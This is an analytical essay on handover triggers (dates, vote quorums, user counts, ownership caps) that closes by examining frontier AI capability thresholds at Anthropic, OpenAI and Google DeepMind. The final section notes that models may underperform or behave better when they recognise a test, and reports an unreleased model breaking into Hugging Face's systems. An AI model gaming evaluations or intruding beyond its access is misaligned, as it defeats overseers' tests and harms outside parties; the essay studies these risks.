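*The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) mainly argues that an average is also a poor guide to any one company. A bad founder may do serious damage in five years, while a good one may still be useful after fifteen. The periods companies choose don't seem to follow from their circumstances. For example, the software company Workday listed in 2012 with a twenty-year sunset, when its founders were 71 and 46. Fisch and Solomon could name only three companies that had reached a sunset date: Groupon, MaxLinear and Texas Roadhouse.

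They also warned that in the last years before the date, a founder has more reason to take personal benefits while still in control, for instance by sending a good opportunity to another business or selling the controlling shares at a high price. This is plausible, but they argued for it without measuring it. The same problem could arise before any handover with a known date.

Fisch and Solomon prefer sunsets that depend on events, such as the founder's departure or a fall in the founder's stake. The review site Yelp's sunset took effect in 2016, when the founders' high-vote shares fell below 10% of the total. Such events are more closely tied to the founder's incentives than a birthday is. But Adams and Ferreira report that an earlier paper by Kim and Michaely found that, although two-thirds of dual-class companies had sunsets, most depended on share transfers or ownership levels that the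 controller could influence. Only 15% of the companies that listed with extra votes between 1994 and 2015 had abolished them by the end of the study. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's controlling share at Anthropic has no expiry date.

Fisch and Solomon doubt that letting shareholders vote on an extension would correct a badly chosen date, because public shareholders gain control by voting no. In *Extending Dual Class Stock*, Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2023) argue that large investment institutions will almost always refuse an extension, even when it would help the company, and that founders who expect a refusal will ask for a longer period at the start. A Delaware court did uphold an extension in 2022 at The Trade Desk, an advertising company whose founder was a client of Berger's law firm. Berger, Fisch and Solomon propose writing the terms of any extension into the charter before listing,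 including who must approve it and what the company must have achieved. That would make the date more predictable, but it would also bring back the measurements that a date was supposed to avoid.

### Deadlines in technical projects

Public shareholders can vote as soon as they own shares, but in a technical project the successor may not exist yet when the founders choose the date. This makes it much harder to decide what happens on that day.

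In 2015, miners ran the Ethereum network by competing to add blocks of transactions, which took large amounts of computing power. The developers planned to replace them with validators, who put up ETH as a deposit that they can lose if they cheat. That September, the developers added code known as the "difficulty bomb", which would make mining harder by an amount that doubled every 100,000 blocks, or roughly every 16 days. Blocks would arrive more and more slowly until the old system became useless. By October 2017, a block took about 30 seconds, around twice the usual time, and the validator system was far from ready. The developers then postponed the bomb six times.

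| Upgrade | Date | Blocks added to the delay | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | 16 October 2017 | 3,000,000 | Miners' reward cut from 5 to 3 ETH per block, among other changes |
| Constantinople | 28 February 2019 | 2,000,000 | Reward cut from 3 to 2 ETH, among other changes |
| Muir Glacier | 2 January 2020 | 4,000,000 | Nothing |
| London | 5 August 2021 | 700,000 | Reform of transaction fees, among other changes |
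| Arrow Glacier | 9 December 2021 | 1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Gray Glacier | 30 June 2022 | 700,000 | Nothing |

The delays came to 11.4 million blocks, or about five years. Validators finally took over on 15 September 2022.

Postponing the bomb was sensible because the validators' own chain did not start until December 2020. Before then, the bomb would have crippled the network without putting anyone else in charge. But everybody could see that the developers would rather postpone the bomb than let it cripple the network, which must have weakened the threat.

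The bomb probably still did some good, because it meant the miners couldn't stay simply because nobody acted. Each extension needed new software that almost everyone on the network had to install, so the developers had to explain in public why they weren't finished. The first two extensions also cut the miners' pay per block, which made delay less attractive to the group that gained most from it. Nobody knows whether the switch came sooner as a result, because we can't observe what Ethereum would have done without the bomb. The deadline bound only people who kept running the same software. A group of miners who wanted to carry on after the switch removed the bomb from their copy of the code and started a separate network.

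Libra, a digital currency that Facebook and 27 other organisations announced in June 2019, had a softer deadline. Approved members would run the network at first. The founders promised in their white paper that, within five years of the public launch, they would begin moving to a network anyone could help run. The project dropped this plan in a revised white paper in April 2020. Regulators had worried that unknown operators might take over the system and remove its safeguards against financial crime. The project, later renamed Diem, never launched and sold its assets in early 2022.

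The regulators' worry was reasonable, and keeping known operators may have been the right decision. But the five-year promise had almost no force. The members only had to *begin* the change within five years of a launch they controlled. Nobody outside the group had a right to insist on the handover, and the members would have faced no consequences for missing the deadline. A date is hard to dispute only if the contract also specifies when the period starts and what must be finished by the end of it.

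Hester Peirce, another SEC commissioner, proposed a deadline with a clearer consequence in February 2020. She wanted to solve a problem for new token projects. A network can't pass to its users until they hold tokens, but selling tokens while the founders still run everything may break securities law. Her safe harbour would have exempted a project from registration for three years if it published information about its code, plans and founders' holdings. By the end of the three years, the network would have had to be either in real use or free of control by any one person or group.

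Peirce's revised version of April 2021 required an exit report at the end of the grace period. In it, either an outside lawyer would explain why the network had met the test, or the team would announce that it would register the tokens. A network could not count as decentralised if the founding team still owned more than 20% of the tokens or of the means of reaching agreement on the ledger. The SEC did not adopt either version at the time, so nobody knows how projects would have behaved. Teams might have rushed an unsafe handover to avoid registration, and each team would have been paying the lawyer who judged its network.

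The proposal still handles an unready successor better than the bomb or Libra's promise did. If the three years ended before the successor was ready, the founders would keep running the network and lose only their exemption from the rules that other companies selling securities must follow. Following those rules would be expensive, but it wouldn't give users' money to someone who can't look after it.

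### When the date should decide

A date makes a good main trigger when the successor could already do the job and the greater danger is that the holder stays too long. Dual-class companies are close to this case, although the right number of years is uncertain. A date also suits a promise to end a privilege, as in Peirce's proposal, because nobody has to take over a difficult task. A date may even be the least bad choice when only the holder can measure readiness and would lose power by reporting it honestly.

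Where an unready successor could do lasting harm, handover should depend first on the successor's reliability. A proof system doesn't become less likely to contain a fatal bug just because five years have passed. The date should only be a backstop that limits how long the holder can stall by changing definitions or moving a threshold. Anthropic's four-year limit for its trust worked this way.

The person writing a backstop still has to decide what happens if the date arrives and the successor isn't ready. Forcing the transfer is dangerous, but if the holder can extend its own power, the backstop becomes a decision date. It is safer to take something away from the holder without giving it to the unready successor. The clause could stop the holder's fees, for example, or let an outsider decide when the successor is ready. Extensions should be short and should need the consent of someone who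 gains nothing from either answer, since the holder will tend to favor an extension and the successor will tend to oppose it. The clock should start when the parties sign, because otherwise a holder who controls the launch date can postpone the deadline indefinitely.

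## Counting users, votes and holdings

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let users vote on changes to its terms of use and privacy policy. The result was binding on the company if more than 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

No vote came close to the required turnout. The first, in April 2009, drew more than 600,000 of 200 million users (ABC News, *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*). The second, in June 2012, drew 342,632 of 900 million (Silicon Republic, *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*, 2012). The last, in December 2012, drew 668,872 votes, according to Facebook's vice-president for communications (Schrage, *Our Site Governance Vote*, 2012).

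| Vote | Active users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | over 600,000 | about 0.3% |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% |
| December 2012 | 1.01 billion | 303 million | 668,872 | 0.07% |

For every 100 people who joined Facebook, the rule required 30 more votes. That would not matter if newcomers voted as often as everyone else, but the number of users grew fivefold between the first and last votes while the number of voters hardly changed. In 2009, 60 million votes would have been just enough. In December 2012, the same number would have been a turnout of about 6%, and reaching 30% would have required another 243 million votes within a week.

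A fixed number has the opposite problem. Facebook held a vote only if more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change. In 2009 that was one user in about 29,000, and by the end of 2012 it was one in 144,000. As Facebook grew, it became easier to force a vote but harder to win a binding one.

Facebook also decided who counted as an "active" user. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* reported criticism that a person could count as active without visiting facebook.com. Counting these people raised the number of votes needed, even though they were less likely to hear about the vote.

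A minimum turnout also rewards people for not voting. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users must vote, 200 oppose the company's plan and 120 support it. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 320 and the plan is rejected. But if the supporters don't vote, turnout is only 200, so the vote doesn't count and the company can do as it likes.

In December 2012, 88% of voters wanted to keep the existing documents, which included the right to vote. Facebook replaced them anyway and ended the votes. During the June vote, a post from the Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice* had argued that Facebook designed the quorum to fail. That is hard to prove, and Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* shows that the company did tell people about the last vote. But Facebook had known since 2009 that about 0.3% of users voted. It said then that it would consider lowering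 the 30% quorum, and still had not done so three years later. In 2009 it was content with the users' choice and planned to adopt it despite the low turnout, so the threshold mattered only when users disagreed with the company.

### Counting tokens at EOS

EOS, a blockchain launched in June 2018, transferred control once voter turnout reached a set threshold. At first, appointed "block producers" ran the network, adding transactions to the ledger. Under the launch plan that EOS Authority published, elected producers would replace them as soon as holders had locked up and voted with 15% of all tokens. Until then, nobody could move any tokens.

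There were about a billion tokens, so the threshold was 150 million. After several days of voting, holders had committed only about 100 million, according to Finance Magnates' *EOS is Crawling Towards Mainnet Activation*. MIT Technology Review's *EOS’s $4 billion crypto democracy has just launched* suggested several reasons. Voters had to use their private keys, the secret codes that control their tokens, and a mistake could be costly. People who kept their tokens on an exchange might not have had the keys. Large holders may also have been waiting to see what others did.

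The vote passed 15% on 14 June, and 21 elected producers took over. A day later, the vote total was above 216 million (Golovtchenko, 2018, *Largest ICO Project to Date Goes Live After Voting Threshold Reached*). The late rush is consistent with large holders having held back, but doesn't prove that they did.

Golovtchenko wrote that 15% of token *holders* had voted, but the plan's threshold was based on tokens. Suppose an exchange keeps 150 million tokens for 400,000 customers. The exchange has the keys, so its managers could meet the threshold with one decision, even if no customer had an opinion. Three investors with 50 million tokens each could do the same. They would give up very little, because EOS gave the tokens back afterwards.

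Two of the 21 winners, Bitfinex and Huobi Pool, belonged to exchanges, according to the list in CryptoSlate's *EOS Blockchain Goes Live as Voting Target Reached, Block Producers Selected*. This doesn't show that either exchange voted with its customers' tokens. It does show that exchanges wanted the job, and an exchange that wants the job has a reason to use whatever votes it holds. (Takeovers by token vote are a danger after a handover too.)

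EOS reached its threshold partly because it counted tokens, many of which were held by a few parties, and partly because failure hurt almost everyone. All the tokens were frozen until the threshold was met, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to help meet it, whoever won. At Facebook, a vote that fell short left the company in control. Anyone setting a minimum turnout should therefore ask who gains if people don't vote. If the party already in control gains, the threshold will probably be too hard to reach. If nobody gains, people may rush to meet it without caring much about who takes over.

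### Who counts as a user

The longest-running arguments about counting users concern the European Union's Digital Services Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. A designated service must assess the risks it creates, submit to independent audits and pay an annual fee, among other duties. The threshold transfers no control, but companies have good reason to dispute it, so it is a useful test of how well a count of users withstands challenge.

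Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and also lets other sellers use its site. Only the second activity makes it a platform under the law. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, a figure based on the other sellers' share of sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Some product pages didn't show who the seller was until the shopper chose a size. Zalando couldn't say which visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could assume that all of them had.

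Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method led to "incoherent, uneven application of the law". It has appealed, arguing among other things that the court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). The complaint about the method is fair, but the court's approach gives companies less reason to keep poor records, which could otherwise lower their count. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* now shows two figures from Zalando, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for other sellers' content. If the appeal court accepts the second figure, Zalando is well below the threshold.

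The same list gives two figures for LinkedIn, 45.2 million users who log in and 132.5 million visits by people who don't. For WhatsApp, the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) relied on the number of people using Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public, because private messages fall outside the platform rules.

Telegram, a messaging app with similar public channels, has stayed below the threshold by its own count. It reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). That August, the Commission's research centre was checking whether the true number was higher, as Ukrainska Pravda's *The EU is checking whether Telegram concealed the number* (2024) reported. Telegram has since stopped giving a figure, and its *User guidance for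 the EU Digital Services Act* states only that, as of August 2025, the relevant parts of the service had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users.

Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026), in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, doubt this, because Telegram's worldwide total has passed a billion and anyone can read its public channels without subscribing. The Commission could adopt a binding method of counting but has issued only guidance. Their suspicion is reasonable, but no public evidence confirms or refutes it. Telegram may be under-counting, or it may be counting only public channels, as the law arguably allows. The chat service Discord also gives no number, only "well below 45 million", so a vague figure alone is weak evidence of under-counting. Some companies do report figures just above the threshold. The games platform Roblox declared 46.6 million,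 and the Commission designated it.

### ChatGPT and the speed of the count

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to pass the threshold of 45 million users. OpenAI reported about 41 million EU users of its search feature for the six months to March 2025. By October the figure was 120.4 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). Nobody disputed that ChatGPT had passed the threshold, but there was disagreement over whether a service that writes answers instead of returning links counts as a search engine.

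The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI had reported 159 million ChatGPT users for the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The extra duties will begin about 15 months after OpenAI published a user count well over twice the threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had set out ways to designate the chatbot three years earlier.

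Part of the delay came from the metric, a six-month average that lags behind a fast-growing service and that companies publish only twice a year. But most of it came from the definition, which was written before chatbots were widely used for search. A handover clause that counts "users of the network" could have the same problem if people later reach the network through another company's app.

The Commission can also withdraw a designation when a platform falls below the EU threshold. It designated Stripchat, a pornography site, in December 2023 and withdrew the designation in May 2025 after finding that the site had fewer than 45 million users. The extra duties ended four months later. Stripchat's owner had also gone to court, claiming that the Commission relied on inconsistent data from third parties. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group, replied in its submission *EU Court of Justice* that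 the owner itself had supplied the data. The General Court rejected the challenge in October 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

### Changing the product to change the count

Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. One of its thresholds is 10,000 active business users a year. This was awkward to apply to Facebook Marketplace, where people mostly sell things to each other and businesses don't necessarily identify themselves. The Commission therefore treated a user as a business if they posted at least 28 listings in a month, mostly in the same category.

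On 31 July 2023, Meta limited every Facebook Marketplace user to 20 listings a month, according to PPC Land's *EU court kills Meta’s Marketplace gatekeeper status but keeps Messenger*. Nobody could then post the 28 listings that the stand-in required, so it could no longer identify any businesses, however many were still selling. The European Commission nevertheless gave Marketplace gatekeeper status five weeks later, describing the limit as a future change. In June 2026, the General Court of the European Union annulled the Marketplace part of that decision in *Meta Platforms Inc v European Commission*.

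The limit may have driven some businesses away, which would make the drop partly real. But a business could also keep operating with 20 listings and no longer be counted. The Commission had chosen a metric that the company could change through the design of its product. A founder can change most measures of a network's use in the same way. If a handover depends on the number of weekly transactions, for example, the founder can reduce that number by letting users combine several payments into one.

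The certifier's counting method can also fail for legal reasons. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU annuls DSA fees for Meta and TikTok*, the General Court annulled the 2023 fees the Commission had charged Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had adopted its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. A private contract can avoid this by including the counting method in the text both sides sign.

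### Staying just below the line

A single company with 41 million users is very weak evidence of whether companies avoid thresholds. The best evidence comes from French labour law, which imposes many duties once a firm has 50 employees. These include setting up a works council and following a more demanding procedure for large layoffs.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. In one year's data on manufacturing, 416 firms had 49 employees and only 160 had 50. The two numbers should be close if the threshold had no effect. In their model, the rules cost a firm above the threshold about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. So a fairly small burden produced a large gap, and losing control of a company would matter far more to most founders.

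The count does not show whether the missing firms stayed small or misreported their size. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu (2022) compared official records and attributed much of the gap to under-reporting. The distinction matters to someone writing a trigger because an audit can catch a false report but can't do much about a founder who really does stop expanding at 49. In that case, the promise has made the system less useful and delayed the handover.

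### Fake accounts

When people want a threshold to be reached, the count tends to come out too high. Blockchain projects have learned this from airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its early users. The tokens often carry votes, so an airdrop also decides who will belong to the body that takes control. If each account gets a share, people can get more tokens by opening many accounts.

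In 2022 Hop, a service for moving tokens between rollups, planned an airdrop of its voting token and listed 43,058 accounts that met its criteria. The team then looked for groups of accounts that seemed to belong to one person, such as those funded by the same source, and removed 10,253 accounts, or 24% of the list. The true share of duplicates could be higher, since the team could only remove those it detected, or lower, if it excluded some honest users by mistake.

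Hop, like any project planning an airdrop, could choose its criteria after people had already used the service, so users had to guess what would count. A handover trigger has to be public from the start so that people can hold the founder to it, but then anyone who wants to fake the count knows exactly what to fake. Faking can also be quick. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón found Telegram channels that each passed 10,000 subscribers almost overnight, which they think is consistent with bought accounts.

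Counting tokens or money removes the reason to open extra accounts, because a person with 1,000 tokens has the same weight with one account as with ten. But it brings back the EOS problem, in which a few large holders can supply the whole amount. Checking people's identities would help with both problems. It would also exclude users who can't show identity documents and those who choose not to, including many blockchain users.

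### Limits on ownership

Another approach is to check that nobody holds too much. The CLARITY Act, a US bill on regulating digital assets, does this in its test for a "mature" blockchain. The House of Representatives passed the bill 294 to 134 in July 2025, but Senate committees drafted their own versions, so the current text may differ from the House version.

Broadly, the House bill treats a blockchain as mature if it works, is open to everyone, follows public rules written in code and is under nobody's control. Under the last condition, no person, or group under common control, may own 20% or more of the tokens or direct 20% or more of the votes, the same figure as in Peirce's proposed safe harbour. The project certifies that it meets the test, and the SEC has 60 days to object. Certification doesn't transfer any power, but it rewards founders for having given some up by easing their duties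 to publish information and the limits on selling their own tokens.

The founders therefore want to pass, and they can do so in several ways without losing much influence. They could move tokens to a foundation run by friends. The law would still count those tokens as theirs if the foundation is under common control, but common control can be hard to prove when owners are anonymous. They could also create more tokens.

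Suppose founders own 300 million of a billion tokens, or 30%. They issue 510 million new tokens to users, which lowers their own share to 19.9%, so they meet the limit without selling any tokens. If a fifth of the other tokens vote, roughly the level EOS had reached a day after its launch, the founders cast 300 million of 542 million votes, or 55%, and still win every vote.

The 20% limit would work better if it applied to the votes people cast. A clause could require, for example, that the founders' tokens had not decided any vote in the past year. Founders would find it harder to meet that condition by issuing tokens to people who never vote, though they could still arrange a year of votes on trivial matters.

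### When size is worth counting

No well-known project seems to have promised to hand over control at a stated number of users. Facebook's rule is the closest, but it offered only a veto over two documents. Anthropic's trust had milestones based on money raised, which measures size but not use. Obscure examples may exist, but the idea sounds so natural that the lack of a prominent one is surprising.

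Founders may avoid such a promise because they have seen how easily people can fake a count. A better reason to avoid it is that growth usually has little bearing on who should be in control. In the earlier example of a payment network, the expected loss was lower with staff in charge than with software. If the network doubles in size, both losses double, so the decision matters more, but the staff are still the better choice.

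Size matters when the successor's reliability depends on it. A vote among twelve token holders is easy to buy, and a network that relies on outsiders to catch false results needs enough of them to be watching. In those cases it makes sense to count the people who will do the work. L2BEAT sets such a threshold by requiring five outside parties able to challenge a false result. Five named organisations are far easier to check than 10,000 accounts, because someone can call them and ask who pays them.

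## Measuring what an AI system can do

To measure what an AI system can do, a company has to set it tasks and infer from the results what it could do elsewhere, for people who may try harder than the testers did. Nobody can count its abilities directly, as Facebook counted votes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published scaling policies with capability thresholds. The first three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

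These thresholds rarely transfer control. But anyone who promises to give up power once an AI system reaches a certain ability will need the same kinds of definitions and tests, so the companies' experience is the best evidence on whether such a trigger can work.

### The thresholds in three policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the second when it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers AI systems with so much access and responsibility that their sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.

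The fourth threshold, for automated research, comes closest to a measurable quantity. Anthropic will consider it met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress reaches, or is expected by Anthropic to reach, double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

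None of the four thresholds has a fixed test. Anthropic's experts collect evidence in a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. For each threshold, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. At the first threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include filters against dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

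OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the full wording of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra reached. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI starts with automated tests that are easy to repeat, then has experts study the model more closely. Changes to the framework, like decisions under it, go from the Safety Advisory Group to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

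Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The September 2025 version set the level for cyberattacks at the point where a model's help to attackers would add expected harm "at severe scale". Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the warning for cyberattacks in 2025, although Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

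In an April 2026 update to its post on the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked" capability levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed them but called the new section on governance thin and found that the framework still depends on internal judgement. The other two policies largely depend on it too. In all three, the company that has to act when a threshold is crossed also wrote the threshold and can change it.

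### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause came with a testing schedule meant to detect dangerous abilities in time. The schedule was based on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while the dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test without reaching the dangerous ability.

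This arrangement lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its methods could not give confident estimates of the sixfold margin. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best results from a model. The new version dropped the sixfold figure. It also doubled the three-month interval, because the short schedule had led to rushed work, and replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

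| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards are not ready; sets tests in advance |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with an overall argument; a model's ability to survive and copy itself now leads only to further tests and preparation |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
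| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies what a doubling of progress means |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives the trust a say in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of weapon |
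| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the automated research threshold |

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argued that if careful companies paused and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race can make it, and it applies most strongly when the models are most dangerous.

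Anthropic's policy still includes two promises to delay. If the company is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risk well and that its own safeguards are worse. The policy acknowledges that both promises depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic may be unable to establish. In November 2026, the company voluntarily postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. This shows that it is willing to wait, but outsiders could not have relied on the delay in advance.

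### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice to make a weapon. But the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release a model with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had shown this for earlier models but couldn't for Opus 4.

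In one of the tests, people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model, people who had only the internet scored 25% on average and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The margins of error were wide, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon. Even so, the result was too high for Anthropic to be confident that the model was safe without further protection.

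The safeguards included software that checked requests and answers for help with such weapons. Anthropic also tightened the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It described the step as precautionary and left open removing the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

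Being unable to rule out a capability is a good enough reason to add a safeguard, but not to transfer control. Suppose extra protection costs $1 million and releasing a dangerous model without it would cost $100 million. The protection is worth buying if there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. Now suppose a company will permanently hand control to an AI system once the system is capable enough. Handing over too early would cost $50 million, and delaying the handover once the system is ready would cost $10 million. The company should hand over control only if it is more than about 83% sure that the system is capable enough.

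### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI began in the same way with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and advice from experts, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. Its earlier models had reached only the High level. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

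OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays and extra computing this involved. The company stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and on 18 August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. Staff were expected to pause the activity if a serious alarm went off and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the threshold, but also because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

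After more tests, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with its firm finding of 1 September. The company went from the first warning to a product in less than four weeks. Most of its new security rules came after the warning, so the safeguards for the highest level were not ready when a model seemed to reach it.

Independent evidence came three months later, on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Both models took over this one without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over. The institute had not planted any weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in.

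The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating. The conditions were easier than in a real attack, since nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. The threshold also refers to "many" real systems, while this test used a single simulated one. Even so, the models succeeded in every completed run at that price, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI issued its warning too early.

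### Why the tests are hard to rely on

Much of the wording in capability thresholds is vague. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice or how many systems count as "many". A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity vague and pointed out a gap in it. The threshold requires a model to automate attacks, but a model could be dangerous long before that if it let ten hackers do the work of a hundred.

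Greater precision creates other difficulties, as Anthropic found with its threshold for automated research. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace this year, but AI systems doing research made up the difference. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, yet the overall pace would be the same as last year. Anthropic's July revision made clear that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration and a steady pace might continue. The company conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders have little chance of checking whether the threshold has been met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

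Tests also become too easy as models improve. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on it in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach the High level. At the UK institute, no model had beaten even a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, but within eight months a model had beaten the institute's hardest network.

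An easy test is informative only while models fail it, because failing is good evidence that a model can't do something harder, but passing doesn't show that it can. Once a model passes all the tests, its developer has to rely on opinion. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model, but thought that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next model (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

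Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. With one attempt per system, it scores 10%. With ten attempts, it gets in at least once 65% of the time, and with fifty, 99.5% of the time. An attacker who can try all night for a few hundred dollars will not stop at one attempt, but a company that wants to stay below a threshold can accurately report the 10% figure. A threshold of "50% on this test" therefore means little unless it also fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the budget.

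Testers can also underestimate a model because its users later find better ways to use it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or reason step by step before answering, although any user could have done both. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. But if users find better methods after the test, a model can cross a threshold without being changed.

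Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might do worse than it could, or behave better than it otherwise would, and its score would then show only how it behaves when tested. Anthropic's policy allows for the possibility that AI systems will become better able to detect and manipulate tests. Such manipulation would be especially serious in a handover to an AI system, because the system being tested would gain power by passing. Evidence from long use in ordinary work is harder to distort, though it takes longer to collect and may not include the rare situations that matter most.

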